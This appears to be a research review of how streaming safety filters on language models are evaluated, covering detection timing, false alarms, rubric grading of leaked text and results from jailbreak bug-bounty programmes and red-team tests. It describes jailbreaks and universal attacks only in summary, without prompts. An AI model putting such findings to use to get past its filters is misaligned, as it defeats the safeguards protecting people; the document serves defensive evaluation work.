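GPT-5.5 has a slightly better mean than Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, although it caught far fewer responses within two sentences and fewer within six. A mean can mislead because a few very late detections raise it, while responses the filter never detects do not affect it. Suppose one filter catches 50 of 100 harmful responses at the first sentence and misses the rest, giving it a mean of 1. A second filter catches the same 50 at the first sentence and the other 50 at the fifth. Its mean is 3, which is a worse score, even though the filter does at least as well on every response.

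The "sentences" are also short, averaging about 10 tokens, because the software splits the text at every comma as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. Detection within two "sentences" therefore means detection within about 20 tokens of the start, which is often less than one ordinary sentence.

Kavumba and colleagues sorted 813 unsafe responses by whether the filter stopped them by the end of the labelled sentence (on time), after it (late) or never (missed). They counted a response as stopped only after two alarms in a row. The right-hand column gives false alarms on harmless responses from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

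| Filter | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard-8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard-8B, trained on the worst sampled continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard-8B, trained on the mildest sampled continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard stopped about 22 more of the 813 responses on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream did, at almost the same rate of false alarms.

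Kavumba and colleagues count a stop as "on time" if it comes by the end of the labelled sentence. They chose this cutoff because a harmful sentence usually starts with neutral words and the labels do not show where within it the harm begins. The cutoff is reasonable given those labels, but it is generous, because a filter that fires on the final full stop counts as on time even if the user has received the whole harmful sentence. A tester could give a fuller picture by also reporting how many of the on-time stops came before the labelled sentence began.

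In 91% of the 813 responses, the labelled sentence was the first one. The results therefore mostly show how filters handle answers that turn harmful immediately. They are much weaker evidence about answers with a long harmless introduction, where a filter has more time to forecast but also more time to raise a false alarm.

*AERIC* reports the share of harmful requests for which its filter fires within the first 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens of the answer. Its developers set the filter's threshold to catch as many harmful responses as possible while firing on at most 10% of safe responses in a separate calibration set. On 320 direct requests from the test set HarmBench, the filter fired within 64 tokens for 64% of answers by the open model Qwen3-8B and 47% of answers by Google's Gemma. On 584 requests from SocialHarmBench, the figures were 68% and 74%.

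The stops kept an average of 24 to 42 tokens per answer from the user, depending on the model and test set. *AERIC* calls these tokens withheld, but the model had not yet written most of them when the filter stopped it. Both test sets contain requests without labelled answers, so stopping a polite refusal partway counts the same as stopping a harmful answer, and part of the coverage may come from answers that didn't need to be stopped.

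### Filters that fire before the onset

None of these measures penalises stopping too soon, and all except the on-time category favour the earliest possible stop. Fang and colleagues tested whether leading filters stop a response before any unsafe content appears. For each of their 300 responses with hand-marked onsets, they recorded where three filters fired, as a share of the response's length. Two were Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, the largest version of the Streaming Content Monitor. The third was their own filter, NExT-Guard, which tracks internal features of an existing safety classifier and needs no token labels for training.

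Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B stopped responses near the beginning much more often than harm began there. NExT-Guard's stops clustered around the same positions as the onsets of harm. Fang and colleagues conclude that the other two filters react to individual keywords and stop responses prematurely.

The curves cover the whole sample and don't match each stop to the onset of harm in the same response. They can still show that the two early filters stopped some responses before harm began. If 60% of stops but only 30% of onsets fell within the first tenth, then at least 30% of the responses must have stopped before their onset. The curves are weaker evidence in NExT-Guard's favour. Suppose harm begins a tenth of the way into one response and halfway through another. A filter that stops the first response halfway through and the second after a tenth is late on the first and early on the second,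 but it produces the same curve as a perfect filter.

People who build forecasting filters can also reply that a forecast is meant to stop the answer before the onset. In the invented answer, the filter needed 40 tokens after the onset to reach enough confidence to stop, and the user received them. A filter that judges only the text so far will often need some harmful text before it can detect harm. Unless the service holds text back, the only way to avoid releasing that text is to stop earlier, based on where the answer is heading. By this argument, a filter whose stops closely match the onsets leaves too little margin, because any stop that comes slightly late releases harmful text.

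The argument is sound for responses that do turn harmful, and Fang and colleagues' sample contained only those. Such a sample can't show whether a filter forecasts well or fires on any answer about a sensitive topic, because both kinds of filter stop harmful responses early. They differ on harmless answers about the same topics, which a filter that forecasts well allows to continue.

### What early stopping does to harmless answers

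Yu and colleagues' results show that an indiscriminate filter can look fast. On StreamSafe, their own test set, LlamaGuard3-8B detected 75% of harmful responses within two sentences, second to SentGuard, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless responses. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream detected only 37% of harmful responses within two sentences but flagged 13% of the harmless ones. Ranking the two by speed alone would put LlamaGuard3-8B first, even though it would have cut off more than half of the harmless responses.

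*PGuard* gives false-alarm rates for the response-checking filters that Fang and colleagues compared. OR-Bench is the same kind of test set as XSTest, and WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots.

| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 0.8% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| SCM-7B | 6.3% | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| NExT-Guard | 58.4% | 29.9% | 8.1% |
| PGuard, on Qwen3-8B with moving averages | 2.4% | 6.5% | 4.4% |

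Crude keyword matching alone does not explain these results. Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped Fang and colleagues' harmful responses early but almost never stopped a harmless one in this test, so its early stops look more like good forecasts. SCM-7B fits the keyword explanation somewhat better. NExT-Guard's stops clustered around the onset, yet it flagged more than half of the harmless XSTest responses.

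The comparison comes from the makers of a competing filter, who had to set NExT-Guard's threshold themselves because no official setting was available. They also ran it on a different base model from the one in Fang and colleagues' main tests. A better threshold might reduce its false alarms considerably. Even so, the figures show that how early a filter stops harmful responses is a poor guide to how it handles harmless ones.

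False-alarm rates vary between testers too. Kavumba and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B flagged 4.6% of their harmless XSTest responses, Yu and colleagues found 3.8%, and *PGuard* reports 0.8%. The three teams probably used different responses or settings. Combining a timing figure from one paper with a false-alarm rate from another therefore doesn't describe a filter fairly.

Developers can reduce false alarms by making a filter wait for more evidence. The Streaming Content Monitor stops a response only after it has flagged k tokens. As Li and colleagues raised k, the share of its alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses it caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A higher k also means the filter releases more text before it stops a response. *AERIC* instead smooths its score: each new token contributes 30% of the current value, and earlier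 tokens contribute the rest. If the raw score jumped from 0 to 1 and stayed there, the smoothed score would pass 0.5 at the second token and 0.8 at the fifth. The filter also subtracts a separate score for signs that the answer is supportive or calming, because emotional language in a safe reply can otherwise trigger a false alarm.

How much it helps to wait for a run of high scores before stopping a response depends on whether the filter's scores stay high. *PGuard* compares versions that remember earlier tokens with versions that judge each position on its own. Among responses that the filters flagged in one test set, the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row in about 93% of cases for the versions with moving averages, and in 60–69% for the versions without memory. Requiring a long run of high scores would therefore change the results of the versions without memory far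 more.

In the table of StreamGuard's versions, training on the worst sampled continuation instead of the average raised on-time stops from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%. If the same rates applied to a service handling 1,000 answers on sensitive topics, 50 of which would turn harmful, the version trained on the worst continuation would stop about one more harmful answer on time and cut off about 22 more harmless ones. An operator might accept that tradeoff for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but few would accept it for insults.

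A developer can improve any of these timing measures by lowering the filter's threshold, so testers can make timing comparisons fairer by fixing the false-alarm rate first, as *AERIC* does with its limit of 10%. If two filters flag the same share of harmless answers on the same sensitive topics, the one that stops harmful answers earlier is the better forecaster. Sharma and colleagues set similar limits for the full system but did not measure timing. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations, keeping the rate on single-turn WildChat requests to at most 5%, and adding at most 5 points on OR-Bench.

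### When a few tokens carry the harm

Even when two filters have the same false-alarm rate, how early each one stops measures the harm it lets through only if harm builds up steadily through the text. This is roughly true of a long tirade. A filter that stops it halfway spares the reader about half the abuse, and stopping ten tokens earlier or later hardly matters.

A filter can stop a response early and still let through the part that matters. If a user asks for the entry code to someone's home, the code may take up only two tokens, and once the user has them, stopping the rest of the answer achieves nothing. A filter that releases those two tokens and then stops gets a nearly perfect score for timing. Another filter might release 200 tokens of general remarks about locks after the labelled onset, then stop just before the code. It would count as late, although it withheld the only part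 that mattered.

The harm can also depend on which part of an answer gets through. If a procedure is useless without its last step, stopping the answer nine-tenths of the way through could still prevent most of the damage. But a filter that stops an answer after its first sentence could be too late if that sentence names the one ingredient the user could not identify.

Test sets mix these cases. Yu and colleagues' eight categories of harm include hate speech and insults as well as addresses, account passwords and medical records, and their averages weight a sentence from each category equally. Reporting the categories separately would help, since a ten-token delay has different consequences for a password than for a slur. But it would not help within a category such as weapons, where one released sentence may repeat encyclopedia material and the next may supply the missing detail. To tell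 such sentences apart, someone has to read the released text and compare it with what a full answer would have contained.

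## Scoring the released text against the unfiltered answer

The user keeps whatever text the service released before a stop. If a filter stops an eight-step answer after five steps, the user has the same five steps as someone whose answer ended there on its own. On this view, a tester should grade the released text and ignore the block, because the block affects only text the user never received.

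Grading by content can also work in a filter's favour. If an unblocked response is vague or off the point, a tester who counts unblocked responses records it as a leak, while one who grades its content gives it a score near zero.

Anthropic's researchers measure how much a filter let through by using a rubric, a list of key points taken from a helpful-only model's answers. A grader then looks for those points in other texts. Sharma and colleagues used rubrics to grade both their human and automated tests, and Cunningham and colleagues used them again a year later.

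### From unfiltered answers to a score

As a harmless example, imagine a service that forbids baking advice, and a user who asks it how to make a sourdough loaf. To grade what the user receives, a tester following Sharma and colleagues would go through these steps:

1. **Collect unfiltered answers.** The tester puts the plain question, without a jailbreak, to a helpful-only model five times.
2. **Extract the key points.** A language model lists the specific information in each answer, typically 8 to 18 points. Phrases that serve the same purpose form one point, so "a Dutch oven" and "a heavy pot with a lid" count once. The model has instructions to leave out general knowledge, safety warnings, words from the question and phrases that might appear in a refusal.
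3. **Merge the lists.** A language model combines the five lists into one rubric, mostly keeping points that appear in the majority of answers. For the loaf, suppose 12 remain: feeding the starter, the ratio of flour to water, the amount of salt, a rest before kneading, folding, the length of the first rise, shaping, a cold second rise, cutting the crust, the oven temperature, steam, and cooling.
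4. **Find the average unfiltered score.** The tester grades the five original answers against the merged rubric. If they score 9, 7, 8, 9 and 7, the average, written α, is 8. An unfiltered answer rarely covers everything, and in Anthropic's tests most covered about two-thirds of the rubric.
5. **Grade the candidate text.** A language model first puts the text into plain English if necessary. A grader then gives one point for each item it finds, with nothing extra for repetition.
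6. **Compare with a threshold.** The tester divides the score by α, or equivalently sets a minimum number of points as a fraction of α.

The table grades several versions of the sourdough answer under the two thresholds that Anthropic used.

| Released text | Points | Share of the average unfiltered answer | Half-detail rule (4 points) | Automated rule (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after a paragraph on the history of bread | 0 | 0% | Fails | Fails |
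| Stopped after the starter | 1 | 12.5% | Fails | Fails |
| Stopped after the salt | 3 | 37.5% | Fails | Passes |
| Stopped after the folding | 5 | 62.5% | Passes | Passes |
| Completed | 8 | 100% | Passes | Passes |

A text "passes" if it contains enough forbidden content to count as a success for the attacker. A stop after the salt could come very early, since an answer that opens with a list of ingredients might fit the first three points into 60 of its 600 tokens. The filter would then have stopped the response a tenth of the way through, but the user would already have more than a third of the content of an average unfiltered answer.

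### Half the detail or a quarter of the topics

In the human tests, Sharma and colleagues required α/2 points, rounded up. In the automated test that produced the 95% figure, they required α/4 points, rounded up, with a minimum of 2. With an α of 8, the thresholds are 4 and 2 points, so the fragment with 3 points counts as a leak under the automated rule but not under the human-test rule.

After the count, the automated test's final grader decided whether the text answered the question. Splitting the grading this way meant that the software marked fewer harmless outputs as harmful. The human programme's rule is stricter about the number of points, but it has no final check, so the count decides the result. The fragment with 3 points could still fail the automated test if the final grader decided that a list of ingredients doesn't explain how to bake a loaf.

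Rounding matters when the rubric is short. If α is 8.4, half of it is 4.2, so the rule requires 5 points, which is about 60% of the average. If α lies between 2 and 4, both rules require 2 points. If α is 2 or less, the automated rule is stricter, but this should be rare because answers typically contain at least 8 points.

A threshold also turns a graded score back into a yes or no, which can hide most of the difference between two filters. Suppose a tester asks ten questions, each with an α of 8. Filter A releases 3 points on every question. Filter B releases a complete 8-point answer on four questions and nothing on the other six.

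| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the unfiltered answer released | 37.5% | 40% |
| Questions passed at half the detail | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Questions passed by the automated rule's count | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The two filters release nearly the same amount in total, but Filter A gets a perfect result under the half-detail rule and the worst possible result under the automated rule. Which filter is safer depends on whether four full answers help an attacker more than the beginnings of ten. Readers can judge this if the tester publishes the scores themselves along with the number that passed.

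### The 2025 human tests

Sharma and colleagues paid participants in their bug-bounty programme a total of $95,000, according to the half-detail rule. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

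Participants submitted 113 reports of possible jailbreaks for the ten questions. When the team required half as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, nine reports succeeded on more than six questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the team required as much detail as that model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

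The figures for full detail probably understate what participants could have obtained, because they were paid once they reached half the detail and had no reason to look for more. The figures for half the detail may be overstated, because many high-scoring answers exploited the grading, for instance by being very long, and were less useful than their scores suggest.

The questions also varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. If a tester replaced a few hard questions with easy ones, the same filter would appear to leak much more. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that someone planning an attack would need answered.

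A response can score low on the rubric even when no filter has stopped it. When Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the programme's prompts on the helpful-only model, only about 16% reached half the detail. They think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. The other 84% would have scored as failures with no defence at all, so only the 16% can be used to measure how well the defences work. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate only slightly, to the 14% given earlier for the model alone.

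Some attacks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. An answer given under such an attack could easily lose rubric points for reasons unrelated to the filter.

A tester can separate these effects by dividing the released text's score by two different scores. Suppose the helpful-only model's answer to the plain sourdough question scores 8 points, the response to the attack prompt scores 4 with the filter off, and the text released with the filter on scores 3. The user has 3/8, or 37.5%, of a good unfiltered answer, which is the figure that matters for harm. The user also has 3/4, or 75%, of what the attack could have produced, so the filter itself prevented very little.

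### The 2026 tests and their rates

Cunningham and colleagues asked eight questions and applied the same half-detail rule to each answer. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that reached half the detail on more than five of the eight. Because some systems were tested far more than others, they divided the number of these attacks by the number of requests testers sent. They excluded people whose requests the classifiers seldom refused, since those people may not have been testing.

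We calculated the last column ourselves. It gives the range of rates consistent with each count, assuming every request had the same small, independent chance of revealing a vulnerability.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Requests | Rate per thousand requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
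| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal states | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The final system's rate is less than a third of the separate filters' rate, but it is based on a single vulnerability, and the intervals overlap widely. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show, because testers build on their earlier attempts, so their requests are not independent. The team also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with their rubrics, and changing the rewards. The systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

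The rate measures how hard it is to discover an attack, not the share of harmful requests whose answers leak. Someone who finds the one vulnerability in 198,000 requests has detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions and may be able to use the same method on other questions.

The definition also gives the same weight to an attack that barely passes on six questions and one that fully answers all eight, so the paper reports the most successful attacks separately. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the separate filters reached half the detail on every question, as did one of the two in the exchange classifier. Testers found no attack of this kind on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. For the two classifiers in sequence, nobody in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme found universal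 jailbreaks for that system, using considerable effort and automated tools.

In the later rounds, Cunningham and colleagues also raised the payment by 5% for each "strong pass", an answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's score. This gave participants a reason to go beyond half the detail, so a vulnerability scored at half the detail is more likely to show roughly what the participant could get. However, the incentive was small compared with the maximum reward of $35,000.

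### Whether a block set the score to zero

Rubric grading can score the released part of a stopped response, but neither paper's automated tests used it that way. The 2025 test counted any flag as a block, and the separate check that found 117 harmful fragments gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

Cunningham and colleagues used a rubric to grade the complete answers in about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers. They counted an attack as defeated if the classifier would have flagged the exchange at any point, so a stopped response added nothing to the success rate, however much of it the user would have seen. They acknowledge in a footnote that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. By this method, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against one classifier, which reads the protected model's internal states. That figure leaves out any answers the classifier stopped too late.

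The human programme of 2025 seems to have worked differently, giving participants credit for the text they actually obtained, even from flagged answers. The 128-token error described in the first section made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak, and the extra tokens could have raised a score only if graders credited text from flagged answers. This is an inference from one incident. Cunningham and colleagues say that they largely followed the same protocol, but they do not specify how they scored an answer that the classifier cut off.

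If so, the human results already include leakage from stopped responses and the automated results do not. This is another reason not to compare them directly, besides the different thresholds and questions.

A tester could score the released text using material that both teams already had. For each stored answer, the tester would find the token at which the filter first flags the response, include any text that the service would still deliver after the flag, and grade all the released text with the rubric. This would produce scores for the 117 harmful fragments and the thousands of other stopped responses. The tester could then report how many released nothing, how many released a point or two, and how many came close to a threshold.

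### Giving credit for partial disclosure

A tester without a helpful-only model can still grade responses on a scale. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) sorted responses into four levels instead of counting key points. They sent 81 harmful requests, most of them in 14 versions, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 3,312 responses. They also used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

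A full refusal has a weight of 0. A partial leak, in which the model refuses but reveals some specific details, has a weight of 0.33. A majority leak, in which the model provides most of the requested information, has a weight of 0.67, and full compliance has a weight of 1. The graded success rate is the average weight over all responses, while the yes-or-no rate counts only full compliance.

The graded rate was 52.7%, about 30 percentage points higher than the yes-or-no rate of 22.6%. The table shows where the difference comes from. Its shares were calculated from the published refusal rates and the breakdown of the remaining responses.

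| Level | Share of responses | Weight | Contribution to the graded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 28.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Partial leak | 7.0% | 0.33 | 2.3 points |
| Majority leak | 41.6% | 0.67 | 27.8 points |
| Full compliance | 22.6% | 1 | 22.6 points |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju present the difference as leakage that yes-or-no scoring misses in responses where the model only appears to refuse. Small leaks inside refusals account for 2 of the 30 points. Nearly all the rest comes from responses that contained most of what the user asked for, which many testers would call successful attacks. If the yes-or-no rate had counted them as successes, it would have been 64.2%, higher than the graded rate. The size and direction of the difference therefore depend on how much of the request a response must fulfill before the tester counts it as a success.

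Grading made a larger difference for some attacks than for others. Claude Sonnet 4 complied fully with 2% of direct requests and 3% of one group of reworded requests, but its graded rate was 7% on the direct requests and 45% on the reworded ones. Judged by full compliance alone, the rewording would seem to have had almost no effect.

The order of the three models stayed the same under both measures:

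| Model | Yes-or-no rate | Graded rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 | 25.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.9% | 59.5% |

The weighting rests on the assumption that each step up the scale adds the same amount of harm, which the study does not test. If a majority leak were worth 0.5 and a partial leak 0.1, the overall graded rate would fall to about 44%, but the order of the models would not change.

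The judge is a further source of error. It agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 responses. A smaller model that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried first tended to miss leaks behind educational disclaimers. When they repeated 309 combinations of request, version and model ten times each, 92% stayed within one level across all ten runs. That is fairly stable for an average over thousands of responses, but one level is a third of the scale, so the score of any single response is rough. They also gave the judge only the category of harm, withholding the original request so that its wording would not influence the score. The judge therefore had to rate whether a response contained "most" of the requested information without having the request.

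The study used recorded complete responses and did not test text that a filter had cut off. The same four levels would work for released text and would take much less work than building a rubric for every question. They would also be less precise, since a fragment with three of eight key points and one with a single point might both count as partial leaks.

### When points are not equally useful

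A rubric gives one point for each item, but some items can be much more valuable than others. In a sourdough recipe, for example, most people could guess that the bread contains salt, but fewer know how to keep a starter alive, and the loaf can't be made without one. A released text that covers salt, shaping and cooling scores 3 points, while one that covers only the starter scores 1.

Anthropic's instructions for building a rubric reduce this problem by leaving out common knowledge, which removes many of the least useful points, and by grouping alternatives, so that a list of synonyms can't earn several points. The remaining items can still differ in usefulness, and a tester could ask specialists to weight them. But specialists may disagree about whether the starter is worth three times as much as the oven temperature or ten times. Publishing the result under both equal weights and the specialists'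 weights would show whether the weighting matters.

The problem is worst when the user lacked only one fact. The automated rule can't detect a leak of that fact alone, because it requires at least two topics, however useful the first one is. The half-detail rule would also miss it with any rubric of normal length.

One reply is that these rules are meant to measure help to a non-expert, who needs more than a single missing fact. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a multi-step project. The user has a 95% chance of completing a step if the answer is as detailed as the helpful-only model's, 50% if it has half the detail, and 5% if it has less. Based on their most successful participant, they assume that an attacker facing the filters gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95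 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The table applies these assumptions to users who need help with different numbers of steps.

| Steps for which the user needs help | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance of success with the filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 3 | 86% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Under the same assumptions, the filters roughly halve the chance of success for someone missing three steps and hardly change it for someone missing one. The model therefore supports the half-detail rule for novices attempting long projects, but the objection for people who already know most of what they need.

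Sharma and colleagues describe the model as an illustration. It treats all steps as independent and equally difficult, and a real user could recover from some mistakes by asking another question. It also cannot represent a step that only one piece of information can solve. A tester worried about such steps can mark the decisive items in the rubric beforehand and report separately how often any of them reached the user. Identifying these items requires someone who knows the subject well, and the marked list would itself be dangerous to publish.

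### Public knowledge and wrong answers

A rubric may include content found in any textbook, and a filter that releases it has arguably leaked nothing. The instructions to leave out general knowledge, except for points essential to the answer, only partly solve this problem, since Anthropic's graders still had trouble recognising harmless knowledge.

One argument for counting some public facts is that a beginner may not know which of a hundred published facts matter or in what order to use them. An answer that selects and arranges them provides guidance that the separate sources do not. By this argument, the score should reflect how much easier the released text makes the task, even if every sentence in it is available somewhere.

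A rubric also measures agreement with the helpful-only model, which can be wrong. Merging the lists removes a mistake that occurs in only one of the model's five answers, but a mistake that occurs in most of them becomes a key point, and a released text earns credit for repeating it. A released text would earn nothing for a correct method that the helpful-only model never mentions. Specialists could check the rubric for both problems before anyone uses it.

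Scoring the released text as a percentage of the model's own unfiltered answer is misleading when a tester compares filters on different models. Suppose a weaker model's unfiltered answers to the sourdough question average 4 points on a shared rubric and a stronger model's average 10. A filter that releases 50% of the weaker model's points gives the user 2 points, and one that releases 40% of the stronger model's points gives the user 4. The second filter has the lower, and so better, percentage but lets through twice as many points. Reporting the points as well as the percentage avoids this mistake.

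To account for public knowledge, a tester can also grade a text written without the model, such as notes that a non-expert makes after an hour with a search engine. Suppose the notes score 2 of the 12 sourdough points and the released text scores 3. Subtracting the totals suggests that the filter let through one new point, but this is right only if the released text also contains both points in the notes. If the notes cover salt and oven temperature, and the released text covers salt, the starter and the flour-to-water ratio, the user has gained the last two points, and the loaf can't be made without the starter.

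## Scoring the text that was withheld

A filter can make a system look safe while the model behind it still writes harmful text. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of a set of requests, and a filter stops half of those answers before anything harmful gets out. Users then receive harmful answers to 10% of the requests. The developer's next model gives harmful answers to 30% of the same requests, but a better filter stops four-fifths of them, so users receive harmful answers to only 6%. A tester who grades only the released text would see that the product has become safer, but not that the model has become more dangerous.

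The decline matters to anyone who reaches the model without its filter. Azure, for example, completes requests unfiltered when its filtering system is down. Developers also remove filters on purpose, as Anthropic does when it gives vetted partners Mythos 5 instead of Fable 5. Anthropic also thinks that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unguarded model's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

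Users can also evade a filter that is working. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about attacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a longer task, but not reliably the whole task.

A tester worried about these cases grades what the model wrote, whether or not the user received it. There may be little withheld text to grade, because some services hold back only one token, or none, when they block. To get a whole answer, the provider has to either let the model keep writing after the block without sending the rest, or repeat the request with the filter off.

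### What an unread response could contain

A stopped response is an incomplete observation until someone reads the withheld text. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a patient moves away before a trial ends. They know how the patient was doing before the move, but they can't record the patient as cured, and leaving the patient out could distort the result.

In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, the model completes 75 responses, and a grader finds 10 harmful and 65 harmless. The filter stops the other 25, and nobody has read what the model wrote or would have written. The model's harmful rate, the share of requests that would get a harmful answer with the filter off, depends on how the tester treats those 25.

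| Treatment of the 25 stopped responses | Calculation | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 10 of 75 | 13.3% |
| Count them as harmful | 35 of 100 | 35% |

No harm from the stopped responses reached the user, but counting them as harmless when measuring the model implies that the filter was wrong all 25 times. Leaving them out assumes that they were harmful as often as the completed responses, which would make only about 3 of the 25 harmful. That is probably far too low for any useful filter, because a filter stops responses that look harmful. The last row assumes that all 25 were harmful and the filter never made a mistake.

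Without further information, the tester can say only that the rate lies between 10% and 35%. In general, if a tester sends n requests, finds h completed harmful responses and leaves s stopped responses unread, then

h/n ≤ harmful rate ≤ (h + s)/n

The width of this range is s/n, the share of responses that the filter stopped, so sending more requests doesn't narrow it. With 10,000 responses in the same proportions, the range would still run from 10% to 35%. Sampling error widens the range further. With only 100 requests, the 95% intervals around the two ends extend it to roughly 5% to 45%.

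Reading some of the stopped responses narrows the range. Suppose the provider picks 10 of the 25 at random and finds 8 harmful and 2 harmless. The tester now knows of 18 harmful responses and has 15 unread, so the rate for these 100 requests must lie between 18% and 33%. If the other 15 resemble the sample, the best estimate is 30%. The sample has to be random, because a provider that read only the responses with the highest filter scores would overestimate the rate. An outsider can sometimes raise the lower end of the range without seeing any withheld text. If 5 of the stopped responses included harmful text released before the stop, the rate is at least 15%.

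The range also shows when a ranking of two models is unreliable. Suppose a second model behind a different filter completes 15 harmful responses out of 100 and has 2 stopped. Its harmful rate lies between 15% and 17%. The first model's true rate could be twice as high, even though it looks safer whether the tester counts stopped responses as harmless (10% against 15%) or leaves them out (13.3% against 15.3%).

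The same calculation applies to requests that an input filter blocks before the model writes anything. In the earlier example of a product that refused 90 of 100 harmful requests, the filter blocked 60 and the model refused 30 of the remaining 40, so the model alone would refuse between 30% and 90% of the full set. There is no withheld text to read, so only a test with the filter off can narrow this range.

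### Counting the blocks that were mistakes

Reading the 25 stopped responses tells us about the filter as well as the model. If 20 are harmful and 5 harmless, the model's harmful rate is 30%, and a fifth of the blocks were mistakes. The filter caught 20 of the 30 harmful responses, or 67%. Before anyone read the stopped responses, that catch rate could have been anything from 0% to 71%.

Hu and colleagues could show that 104 of 120 blocks removed harmless responses only because people had also labelled the blocked responses. Most developers instead measure the share of ordinary traffic that the system refuses. Sharma and colleagues report this share as a false-positive rate, which was 44% for their prototype and about 1.74% for an improved version covering the same subjects. The increase of 0.38 percentage points for the chemical-weapons filters comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts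 to a net 19 extra refusals.

Treating these refusals as mistakes is reasonable when almost nobody in the sample is asking about weapons. But the result is an average over all subjects, so it can hide that a few users are refused more often. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry.

A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic also doesn't mean that most blocks are correct. The table assumes a service that receives a million requests and a filter that stops 95% of the harmful ones and 0.38% of the harmless ones.

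| Harmful requests | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 3,762 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 3,796 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 3,800 | 98% |

The filter behaves the same way in every row, and only the traffic changes. A developer who doesn't know how rare harmful requests are can't calculate the last column from a refusal rate, but can estimate it directly by reading a random sample of blocked responses. If 150 of 200 sampled blocks were mistakes, the share of mistakes among all the service's blocks would probably be between about 69% and 81%.

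This share matters because a block often leads to further action. In the last row, a provider that suspends accounts after several blocks, or uses blocks to estimate how many people are trying to build weapons, would mostly be counting harmless users.

When a fallback model answers requests that a classifier blocked by mistake, the refusal rate can miss those mistakes. Anthropic tested requests on sensitive subjects that a model should answer. It reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through the API, with its classifiers and the fallback to Opus 4.8 both active, and that Mythos 5 refused 0.03% with those safeguards off. Fable 5's low rate doesn't show that its classifiers made no mistakes, because the test records no refusal when a classifier blocks a harmless request and Opus 4.8 answers it.

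Other evidence suggests that the mistakes were common at launch in some subjects. Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to release Fable 5 sooner. Fable 5 also scored low on GPQA Diamond when testers counted refusals as failures, which shows how often the classifiers flagged ordinary science questions. Counting fallbacks on harmless requests would measure how common these mistakes were without anyone reading the withheld text.

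### The same prompts with the filters on and off

Testers who can switch the filters off can measure the model without relying on withheld text. When Sharma and colleagues reran a tenth of their bug-bounty prompts, the success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model, 14% for the model trained to refuse, 2% with an input filter added and 0.5% with both filters.

Nearly all the protection in this test came from the filters. Training the model to refuse removed 2 of the 16 points, and the filters removed another 13.5. If the filters failed, the same prompts would succeed 28 times as often.

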